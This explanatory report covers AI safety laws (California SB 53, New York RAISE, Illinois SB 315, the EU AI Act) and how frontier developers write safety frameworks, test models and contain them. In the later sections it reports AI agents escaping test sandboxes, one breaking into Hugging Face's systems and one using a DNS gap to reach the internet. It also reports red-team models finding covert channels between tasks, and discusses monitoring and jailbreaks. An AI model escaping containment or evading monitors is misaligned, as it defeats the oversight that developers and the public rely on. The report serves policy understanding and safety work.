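# What stricter AI safety standards require of companies: safety protocols, explanations of AI decisions, and spending on safety research

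## Which companies the rules cover and when they apply

AI safety standards are rules for how companies find and reduce the harm that their AI systems may cause. Some are laws, some are technical standards, and some are promises that a company publishes about its own conduct. For the most capable models, the promises came first. Legislators noted this in the opening findings of the first state law on such models, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). They found that the major developers already published documents on how they handle severe risks, but that not all developers reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

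People who want stricter standards ask companies to follow set procedures for testing and controlling their AI systems, to be able to explain what those systems decide, and to spend money on making AI safer. Legislators have acted on the first two. A minimum budget for safety research is still a proposal, and none of the laws described here sets one.

Two bodies of law matter, and they cover companies based on different criteria. Frontier rules apply to anyone who trains the most capable models, regardless of how customers use them. Decision rules apply to AI of any size that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or medical care. They can therefore cover a credit-scoring model that trains in an hour on one computer but not a giant chatbot that nobody uses for such decisions.

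Which rules apply to a company also depends on its role. The developer (called the "provider" in the European Union's AI Act) builds an AI system, and the deployer uses it in its own work, such as a hospital that buys a diagnostic tool. One company can be both. Under the AI Act, a deployer that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it takes on the provider's duties.

### Frontier rules: size of the model, size of the company

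Three US states have frontier AI laws. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a much broader bill, in 2024 and convened a working group to draft a policy framework. The state's current law, SB 53, carries out the group's recommendations, and the California Assembly's bill analysis described its approach as "very light-touch". In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 while objecting that it lacked "adequate specificity". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and the 2026 amendments brought the act into line with California's law. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026, becoming the third state to act (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), despite the Trump administration's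 opposition to such state laws. Congress has only pending bills, though a June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models.

The three states use the same two thresholds. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, an operation being roughly one addition or multiplication. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that the developer applies. For a model that uses all its parameters (its adjustable numbers) on every token (a fragment of a word), engineers often estimate the total as

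operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³, or about 1.02 × 10²⁶, operations, which is just over the threshold. All three laws cover a company that has started training such a model, even if it hasn't finished.

The other threshold is revenue. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Only large ones must also write and follow a safety framework, a document that sets out which severe risks the company tests for and what it does about them. A start-up that spends $2 billion of investors' money on training but sells little is therefore a frontier developer,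 but not a large one. Because affiliates' revenue counts, a small laboratory owned by a conglomerate with revenue above the threshold is a large frontier developer from its first frontier model.

The laws target catastrophic risk, defined narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes a chatbot that gives thousands of people bad tax advice, even if they lose a lot of money.

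The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate "in whole or in part" in the state, so a developer with no New York office is still covered if it offers its model there. The act exempts accredited New York universities doing academic research.

It is less clear whether 10²⁶ will remain the right threshold. By January 1, 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. Among other things, it must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify that. Revenue meets both criteria fairly well, but training compute is harder for outsiders to verify because often only the developer knows the total.

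The EU's threshold is ten times lower and has no revenue test. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk", meaning risk on a scale that could affect the whole EU market, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. By the estimate above, a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would exceed this threshold. Providers of models above it must notify the European Commission and assess and mitigate systemic risks, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Most of these providers have signed a code of practice on how to do this. Providers of smaller general-purpose models have lighter duties, mostly documentation.

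### Decision rules: what the AI is for

The AI Act's decision rules are its rules for high-risk AI systems, and whether they apply depends on a system's purpose. Annex III lists sensitive uses. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the fields it covers include biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, including credit. Annex I covers AI inside products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices.

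Article 6(3) of the act lets a provider treat a system on the high-risk list as not high-risk if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task. This exemption never applies if the system profiles people, as software that ranks job applicants by their records usually does. The list includes credit scoring but not fraud detection. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026) lists the exemption and the distinction between credit scoring and fraud detection among the subjects of the Commission's draft guidelines on classification, along with hiring systems and AI agents.

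Outside the EU, the rules are less uniform. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* contrasts the RAISE Act with most other state AI laws and bills, which deal with bias, discrimination or consumer deception. New York City, for example, has barred employers since 2023 from using automated hiring tools without a recent independent bias audit. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, counts hiring and loan screening as "high-impact" AI.

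### Start dates

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation published on July 24, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, which had been due to begin in August 2026. The table is current as of early December 2026.

| Date | What starts | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 (in force) | EU rules for general-purpose models | Providers, with added duties above 10²⁵ operations |
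| January 1, 2026 (in force) | California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with added duties for large ones |
| August 2, 2026 (in force) | The Commission's power to enforce the EU rules for general-purpose models | The same providers |
| December 2, 2026 (in force) | EU bans on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | Any company that sells or uses such a system |
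| January 1, 2027 | New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers, with added duties for large ones |
| January 1, 2027 | Illinois SB 315: transparency reports, incident reports, whistleblower protection | All frontier developers |
| January 1, 2027 | Illinois SB 315: disclosure statement, summaries of risk from internal use | Large frontier developers |
| December 2, 2027 | EU high-risk rules for listed uses, including hiring and credit | Providers and deployers |
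| January 1, 2028 | Illinois SB 315: safety framework and independent audit | Large frontier developers |
| August 2, 2028 | EU high-risk rules for AI in regulated products | Providers and deployers |

According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an Annex III system placed on the EU market before December 2, 2027 comes under the rules only if someone substantially modifies it after that date. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2, 2030. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) more precisely limits that deadline to high-risk systems.

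The dates in the Illinois rows need justifying because law firms have described them differently. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives 2027 for the disclosure statement and 2028 for the framework and audit, but no date for transparency or incident reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) has a sentence that begins with January 1, 2028 and then lists the framework, transparency reports and incident reports, so a reader would naturally assume that all three requirements start that day.

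The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027, under Section 99. Only two of a developer's duties, the safety framework in Section 10(a) and the annual audit in Section 10(d), start later, on January 1, 2028. A company that first becomes large after that date has 90 days before the audit duty begins. The provisions on transparency reports, incident reports and internal-use summaries have no separate start date, so they take effect with the act.

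A large developer's transparency report must summarize risk assessments made under its safety framework, but Illinois does not require a framework until 2028. Most large developers would still struggle to argue that they have nothing to summarize in 2027, since California already requires them to have a framework and New York will from January.

### What "stricter" means

People who argue about stricter AI rules often mean different changes to the law, so it helps to separate three steps.

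The lowest level is a duty to disclose. The company must publish or file information, and the state can punish it for failing to do so or for making false statements, but the company largely decides what its safety measures are. SB 53 mostly imposes this kind of duty. A large developer chooses its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how it will respond to them. It breaks the law if it doesn't then comply with what it has published, but a company that promises little has few commitments it could violate.

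The next duty is to have someone outside the company, with access to the evidence, check whether its statements are true. Illinois requires this through its audit. An earlier draft of California's law would have required yearly audits from 2030, according to a digest preserved in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), but legislators removed the clause before passage. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while government bodies verify what they claim. The verification is less developed so far. The state receives incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments, but the law does not provide for an outsider to go into the company and test them, and the report concludes that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

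The strictest rules require companies to meet a safety standard set by someone else, and let an authority keep products that fail it off the market. The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems work this way. So do its rules for models with systemic risk, at least on paper, since the Commission can order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The standard for those models is still loose, because "assess and mitigate" leaves much to judgment.

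Under the AI Act, a maker of hiring software can generally sell its product after assessing it against the requirements itself, without an outside examiner. New York and Illinois both forbid a large frontier developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which covers names, addresses, owners and contacts. The rule is worded like a licence requirement, but no official judges whether the model is safe. In both states, the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees.

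### Three invented companies

Three imaginary companies show how the sorting works in practice.

Calder is a frontier developer in San Francisco that spends $10 billion a year on research and development. It has several billion dollars in revenue, trains models using well above 10²⁶ operations, and sells access to them across the United States and Europe. It therefore qualifies as a large frontier developer in all three states and, in the EU, as a provider of general-purpose models with systemic risk. It is already subject to SB 53 and to the Commission's enforcement powers. On January 1, 2027, the New York act and most of the Illinois act will also apply to it. A year later, it must have a framework that satisfies Illinois and hire an auditor. Halving its research and development spending would not change any of these duties if its models and revenue stayed the same.

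Marlow Bank lends to households in Ireland and the United States and uses AI to score applicants. It trains no model with anywhere near 10²⁶ operations, so it is not a frontier developer and the state frontier laws do not apply to it. Its revenue is far above $500 million, but that threshold adds duties only for frontier developers. In the EU, its scoring system is high-risk. If Marlow buys the system, Marlow is the deployer and the seller is the provider. If Marlow's own staff build it, Marlow is both and has both sets of duties. These duties begin on December 2, 2027, but a system already in service by then is exempt until someone substantially modifies it. Banks regularly retrain and adjust scoring models, so Marlow will have to decide whether each change is substantial. Lending and data-protection laws that predate the AI Act already apply to Marlow in both countries.

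Pinnock has 50 employees and sells software that ranks job applicants. It pays Calder for access to a model and adds its own instructions, scoring rules and screens for recruiters. Pinnock is not a frontier developer because it did not train the model. Its size does not affect this, since the definition has no minimum headcount or revenue. In the EU, Pinnock is the provider of a high-risk system, and the employers who buy the software are the deployers. Pinnock keeps the provider's duties even though it uses Calder's model, because it built the hiring product and put its name on it. Its customers in New York City already need a bias audit before they can use the software, so in practice Pinnock has to help them get one.

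The AI Act makes some allowance for a 50-person firm like Pinnock. Orrick lists simpler templates for technical documentation, more proportionate expectations for quality management, priority access to supervised test environments and tailored caps on fines. Pinnock will still have to document, test and monitor its product under the same high-risk rules as a multinational. The rules won't cover a version released before December 2027 unless Pinnock substantially changes it.

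## Writing a safety framework for the most capable models

California already requires Calder, the invented large frontier developer, to have a safety framework. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers, including Anthropic, that had published one by 2025.

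A framework consists mostly of promises that if a model can do X, the company won't release it, or won't keep training it, without safeguard Y. These promises are hard to write because the company has to define X before any model can do it, and choose Y before anyone knows which safeguards will work.

### What the law requires

SB 53 lists the subjects a framework must address, and the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers similar ones in more detail. Signing the code is voluntary, but if the provider of a model with systemic risk doesn't sign, it must show the Commission that it meets the AI Act's requirements in some other way.

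| Part of the framework | California SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Catastrophic risks, as the law defines them | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation; any others that the provider identifies |
| Triggers | Thresholds for dangerous capabilities, in tiers if the company wishes | Measurable risk tiers, including one that no model of the provider's has reached, and a forecast of when one will |
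| Safeguards | How the company reduces the risks that it finds and protects unreleased models from theft | Safety and security measures for each tier, with a margin for error |
| Decisions | Internal governance, and a review before release or extensive internal use | Named responsibility for managing, overseeing and checking risk |
| Outside input | How the company uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards | Independent evaluators, with some exceptions |
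| Revision | Review at least yearly; publish material changes and the reasons within 30 days | Assess at least yearly; log changes; give the Commission's AI Office the full text |

The main difference is in the rows on risks and triggers. Under SB 53, Calder could address the subject by writing that it will act when a model "poses an unacceptable level of risk", but under the code it needs a measurable tier. However, Californians can read the whole framework, apart from redactions for reasons such as trade secrets or security, while signatories to the code generally need to publish only a summary.

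A company may therefore have more than one framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, addresses both SB 53 and the EU code, and it covers loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI had removed manipulation from its older and better-known Preparedness Framework in April 2025, saying it would handle such risks through its terms of service and by watching for violations (Fortune, 2025). The newer framework covers manipulation because the EU code lists it as a risk.

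Anthropic also keeps its own safety policy separate from the document it uses to comply with state law. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), "catastrophic risk" means harm on the scale of an existential threat or the destabilization of global systems, far above the state laws' threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries. The compliance document covers the statutory definitions. California may therefore be unable to enforce a pledge in a company's well-known framework.

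### Choosing the risks and describing the harm

Companies agree on much of the list. Anthropic's current policy sets thresholds for help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and automated research, especially AI research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Google DeepMind also covers misuse. In April 2026 it merged its category for misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, with the one for automated AI research, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in the Frontier Risk newsletter.

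Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, but the state definition of catastrophic risk includes some cyberattacks, so Anthropic has to cover those in its compliance document.

For each risk, the company then writes a threat model, which describes who would do the harm, how the AI would help them and what else they would need. Suppose Calder is worried about someone with an undergraduate science degree who wants to make a known biological weapon but lacks the skill. This person could use Calder's product with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the safeguards. They could also obtain the model's stolen weights (its parameters) and run it with no safeguards at all. Calder needs both product filters to guard against jailbreaks and better security to guard against theft of the weights, because neither protects against the other threat.

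A threat model can also justify less protection. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed ASL-3, its planned safeguards standard for more dangerous models, so that security measures no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the danger came from large numbers of users reaching a model without safeguards, and that a jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft by one of the few employees capable of it. Eight days after the change, it applied ASL-3 to a model for the first time. The argument is reasonable, but a company that will soon have to meet a standard is not the ideal judge of whether it is too strict.

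### Triggers and safeguards for biological weapons

Anthropic's threshold for known weapons is a model that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use them, with the potential for catastrophic damage. The company promises to keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3. These include classifiers (smaller models that detect and block dangerous requests and answers), exemptions for trusted users only, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and security controls that protect the model's weights.

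Anthropic's threshold for new weapons is a model that can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. For such a model, Anthropic plans to extend the same protections to more kinds of use and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats early. It recommends a standard for the whole industry that is much harder to meet, under which even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to jailbreak or steal the model. That probably requires security around level 4 on a five-level scale from the research organization RAND. Level 4 is designed to withstand most operations by the most capable states. Anthropic doesn't promise to reach that level on its own.

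OpenAI's framework has two capability levels, High and Critical. A model is High in biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, meaning help beyond what they could have got from the tools of 2021. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing such a model. A Critical model could help an expert create a dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole process on its own. OpenAI requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model as well, since it could do harm before anyone outside the company uses it.

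Google DeepMind's trigger, as worded in September 2025, is a model that helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. For misuse risks, the company now requires "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's level 2 with added measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, an internal body must also approve a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough, before the company deploys the model broadly.

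All three companies compare what people can do with the model and without it, but none gives a number. The baseline date matters because if Calder compared each new model with the previous year's, every model might look like a small step while the total help kept growing. OpenAI avoids this by fixing the baseline at 2021. Anthropic uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023, as stated in a footnote to its trigger for new weapons.

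### Making "significant uplift" checkable

Uplift is the extra ability a model gives someone. Suppose Calder's first draft reads: "We will apply stronger safeguards if a model gives novices significant uplift towards a biological weapon." An outsider can't check whether Calder has kept this commitment, because Calder hasn't said who counts as a novice, what they're trying to do, what help they would have had without the model, or how much uplift is significant.

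Anthropic answers some of these questions in footnotes to its higher trigger. The weapon's potential consequences must be at least comparable to those of COVID-19. The team might have millions of dollars and members with recent PhDs from top programs, and the model would replace hundreds of experts. The word "significantly" in the lower trigger has no such footnote.

Calder's second draft could go like this:

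> We recruit people who have a science degree but have never worked with pathogens. We pick half of them at random to use the new model, with its refusals switched off. The others use the internet and the best AI models of 2023. Everyone writes a plan for the same task. Outside specialists, who don't know which group wrote each plan, mark the plans against criteria fixed in advance. The trigger is met unless the 95% confidence interval for the increase in the share of workable plans lies entirely below 20 percentage points.

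Say that each group has 100 people, and that 10% of the plans in the comparison group are workable against 25% in the group with the model. The increase is 15 points. With n people in each group and success rates p₁ and p₂, the margin of error is

1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n] = 1.96 × √[(0.10 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.75)/100] ≈ 0.103,

or about 10 points. The true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 25 points. Since Calder can't rule out 20, the trigger is met and it must apply the safeguards.

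If Calder had written "the trigger is met if we observe an increase of 20 points", it could have carried on after the same result. The wording determines whether an uncertain result triggers the safeguards. Under the stricter wording, Calder would need about 430 people in each group to show that an increase of 15 points is really below 20. It can pay for the larger study or accept the safeguards.

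An auditor could check this trigger from the marked plans and the list of participants, but it still has weaknesses. Calder should explain why it chose twenty points rather than ten. A plan that looks good on paper may fail in a laboratory. Calder could also run the study several times and report only the one it liked, so the framework should require it to register each study beforehand and disclose all of them.

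A numerical threshold can still require judgment, as Anthropic found with its trigger for automated AI research. One way to meet this trigger is for AI progress to double in speed. In Anthropic's example, developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms in a year, a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double speed, they would make two years' progress in one, a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times. But it must also be plausible that AI caused much of the acceleration, which is a matter of judgment. Anthropic revised the trigger in April 2026 and again in July, when it decided that steady progress would not count even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI. Anthropic admits that the trigger "has proven difficult to operationalize".

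### Who decides

Someone must decide whether a model has met a trigger and whether the safeguards are good enough. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide together. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that has no financial stake in the company and elects some of its directors. The board and the trust must approve the decision if it relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose the risk anyway.

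At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. This arrangement depends on staff to do the assessments. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Google DeepMind added a governance section to its framework in April 2026, which the Frontier Risk analysis calls "thin".

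In all three companies, the people who normally have the final say are also responsible for the business. A framework can at least make it harder for them to decide quietly. Calder could write down who may object, require a written answer to each objection, and give its board the power to stop a release.

### What the companies have changed since 2025

Anthropic made the largest change. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this commitment with a list of what it will do regardless of its competitors and a more demanding list of what the whole industry should do, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. It still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, or if all its relevant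 competitors have strong safety measures and its own are weaker.

Anthropic's reason is that total risk depends on every developer. If it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research at the frontier. It acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen.

In exchange, it must now publish a Risk Report on its models every three to six months, including an explanation of why their benefits justify the risks. It must also publish a roadmap of safety goals. One goal was to become better at finding jailbreaks for its chemical and biological weapons safeguards than all the participants in its reward programs combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal on October 6, 2026, almost three months early, using an automated system. The company compared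 that system with the rewards program for its biological weapons classifiers. In April 2026, it gave the trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report.

OpenAI loosened its framework in April 2025. It had said it would release no model above "medium" risk, as Fortune reported, but now it would release high-risk models with appropriate safeguards. The old rule measured the risk that remained after safeguards, so the two rules differed less than their wording suggests. The more important change was that OpenAI would consider relaxing its requirements if a rival released a comparably dangerous model, though it promised to announce any change and to remain more protective than the rival.

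OpenAI's practice has since become stricter, mainly because of cyberattacks. On August 7, 2026, the company announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model in development. By September it had concluded that Astra met the trigger because, given suitable tools, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*). Separately, other OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

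According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused some training for two weeks, kept its largest planned run on hold and extended its monitoring, which it had previously concentrated on the work it considered most dangerous. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model that attacked Hugging Face was not under that earlier monitoring because OpenAI had underestimated it. A framework can fail in this basic way because its safeguards depend on the company's estimate of what the model can do, and if that estimate is too low, the safeguards are not applied.

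OpenAI concluded that it needed to go beyond its Preparedness Framework. In late September it proposed that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* mentions that a new framework is being prepared to make this standard practice.

Google DeepMind has mostly tightened its framework. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced in September 2025 that it would cover a wider range of risks, and the stricter security level followed in April 2026. But like the other two companies, Google DeepMind has tied what its framework can achieve to what competitors do. According to ConductAtlas, it states that its security measures will bring their full benefit only if the rest of the industry adopts them.

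### Whether companies should write their own standard

Critics of this system object that a company sets its own requirements and can change them. In a review of its first year, on its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists several lapses, including a set of tests that it finished three days after the three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, explaining that rushed tests were worse tests. That may well be true, but a company under an outside rule would have had to persuade someone else of it.

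Outsiders who have graded the frameworks found them weak. In July 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit, gave Anthropic's framework 35%, OpenAI's 33% and Google DeepMind's 20%. Later that year its researchers Stelling, Murray and colleagues described the method and assessed twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The 65 criteria, drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, measure how well a company identifies, analyzes and reduces risks, and how well it governs that process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached only 52%. Almost none of the companies had set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or a capability level at which they would pause development.

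These grades assess documents and predate the 2026 revisions. They don't measure whether a company follows its framework or how careful it is in practice. They are better evidence of whether outsiders can hold a company to its word. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the AI Lab Watch newsletter, reached a similar conclusion on that point. It found the 2025 version clearer than the old one but "not much of a commitment" in substance, because the framework didn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

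Defenders of self-written frameworks reply that fixed rules would soon be out of date, and Anthropic's history also supports them. Its 2023 policy required tests that would give warning while a model was still well short of a dangerous capability, with a sixfold buffer in scale. By October 2024 Anthropic had dropped this figure because nobody could reliably predict what a model would be able to do after such an increase. It also stopped automatically requiring stronger safeguards for an early form of autonomous replication, because it had decided that the ability didn't warrant them at that level. If a legislature had made either requirement law in 2023, companies might still be spending effort on it.

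*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, takes a middle view of the 2026 rewrite. It argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its limits than to retain promises it won't follow. It also raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

The reply shows that somebody must be able to change the rules quickly, but not that it should be the company, and the companies themselves don't quite argue that it should. Anthropic writes that third parties should ideally decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether the arguments are adequate. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to establish common safeguards now and strengthen them as capabilities grow. Until a government does this, a company that holds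 itself to a stricter standard than its rivals bears the burden alone. Anthropic gave this reason for retreating from its original pledge.

SB 53 allows a company to weaken a trigger the week before a model would meet it, as long as the company publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Legislators could close this gap and still let companies revise their triggers by requiring that a weaker trigger apply only to models whose training begins after the change.

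## Testing a model, containing it and deciding on release

Suppose Calder now has to apply its framework to Heron, a model it is about to train and expects to be much better than its predecessor at finding security flaws in software. California requires Calder to review its risk assessments and safeguards before it releases Heron or uses it extensively inside the company, but the state hardly regulates the training itself. SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed, would have required safety protocols, cybersecurity protections and a full shutdown capability before initial training began, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Critics called the shutdown rule technically infeasible, and the legislature left all of these duties out of SB 53.

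Calder nonetheless starts its checks before training. The laws don't say who inside a company must sign at each step. Calder could arrange it like this:

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | Forecast of Heron's abilities; results of attempts to break out of the training environment | Permission to start, with conditions for stopping | Heads of research and security |
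| Tests for dangerous abilities | Heron with its refusals switched off and good tools | A finding on each trigger in the framework | Head of evaluations |
| Tests of safeguards | Heron with every filter on; people and programs trying to get past them | A failure rate with an upper bound; a list of successful attacks | Head of safeguards |
| Use by employees | Results so far; monitoring plan | Log of alerts and what caused them | Head of safety |
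| Outside testing | Early access, with and without safeguards | The tester's own findings | The outside tester |
| Safety case | All of the above | An argument that release is safe enough, and a written attack on it | Its author and a separate reviewer |
| Release decision | Safety case, attack and objections | Release, limited release or delay | Chief executive, after informing the board |
| Transparency report | The decision and its evidence | A public document | General counsel |

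In practice the steps overlap. METR compared company policies and found that many companies promise to test models during training and after release, as well as before release.

### Containing the model during training

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes a similar process in three stages: research, use by employees and public release. To move to the next stage, a model must pass a safety review that also covers its safeguards. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article about the document, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during research because it can't yet count on alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend) to prevent harm by itself. Research can also involve larger setups than customers use, such as OpenAI's example of 10,000 agents working together on one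 mathematical problem.

OpenAI rebuilt its research systems after the Hugging Face break-in, carried out mostly by a model it had never planned to release. Each training job now runs in a sandbox that restricts what the model can access. A virtual machine separates the job from the physical computer, and the whole cluster has no connection to the internet. OpenAI then has teams of its strongest models try to break out. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October 2026, lists what these models found, including escapes from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to pass messages between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. These findings support using several layers, since any one of them may have a flaw that nobody has found yet.

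Monitoring is meant to catch what isolation misses. In the system OpenAI described in August, small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any visible reasoning. OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as running the monitored models. An intention to cheat is easier to detect if the model writes it out in its reasoning, and OpenAI tests for this. However, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that a model's reasoning doesn't always accurately reflect its motives, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

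### The power to halt

On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent working on a training task that involved searching found a gap in the training environment's DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop the job. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) discusses the delay alongside calls from US lawmakers for AI "kill switches". Under OpenAI's August rules, staff were supposed to pause the activity behind a highest-priority alert unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. An alert about a model reaching the internet seems to qualify as highest priority.

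The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated, and it added two independent layers of blocking. It also built Control Room, a central system for halting research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* reports that model output stops within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system halts jobs through the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher hasn't written a stop function into their own program. If Control Room itself fails, the models stop too. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because stored permission checks take time to expire, and 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI is trying to cut it to zero.

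Control Room would have made little difference to the September incident if staff had taken just as long to decide, because the 35 seconds start only once someone gives the order. Calder should therefore also set a deadline for the decision. It could let the engineer on duty halt any job without permission, and have the job stop automatically if nobody clears a serious alert within 30 minutes. A false alarm would leave some computers idle. OpenAI's systems now stop a research job automatically if they detect that a model has reached the internet.

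Anthropic argued in August that it didn't need to pause training on its most capable models as long as its safeguards held, and pointed to a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web. It is hard to know whether safeguards will hold. OpenAI paused some of its training in August to strengthen its research environments, but an agent still got out a month later.

### Protecting the weights

Isolation keeps the model in, but Calder also has to keep thieves out, because it can't take back or halt a stolen copy of Heron's weights. How much protection is enough depends on who might try. RAND's five-level scale gives a rough size for each kind of attack:

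| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, a few weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Most operations by the most capable states | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Those states' top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

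Each level requires different measures because it guards against different attackers. OpenAI's framework for legal compliance calls for encrypting unreleased weights in storage and in transit, and for several people to approve sensitive actions, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. Encryption protects the weights if someone steals a disk, but it does less against an intruder on the computers that run the model, since these normally decrypt the weights to use them. Requiring two people to approve any copying of the weights makes it harder for one dishonest or blackmailed employee to take them.

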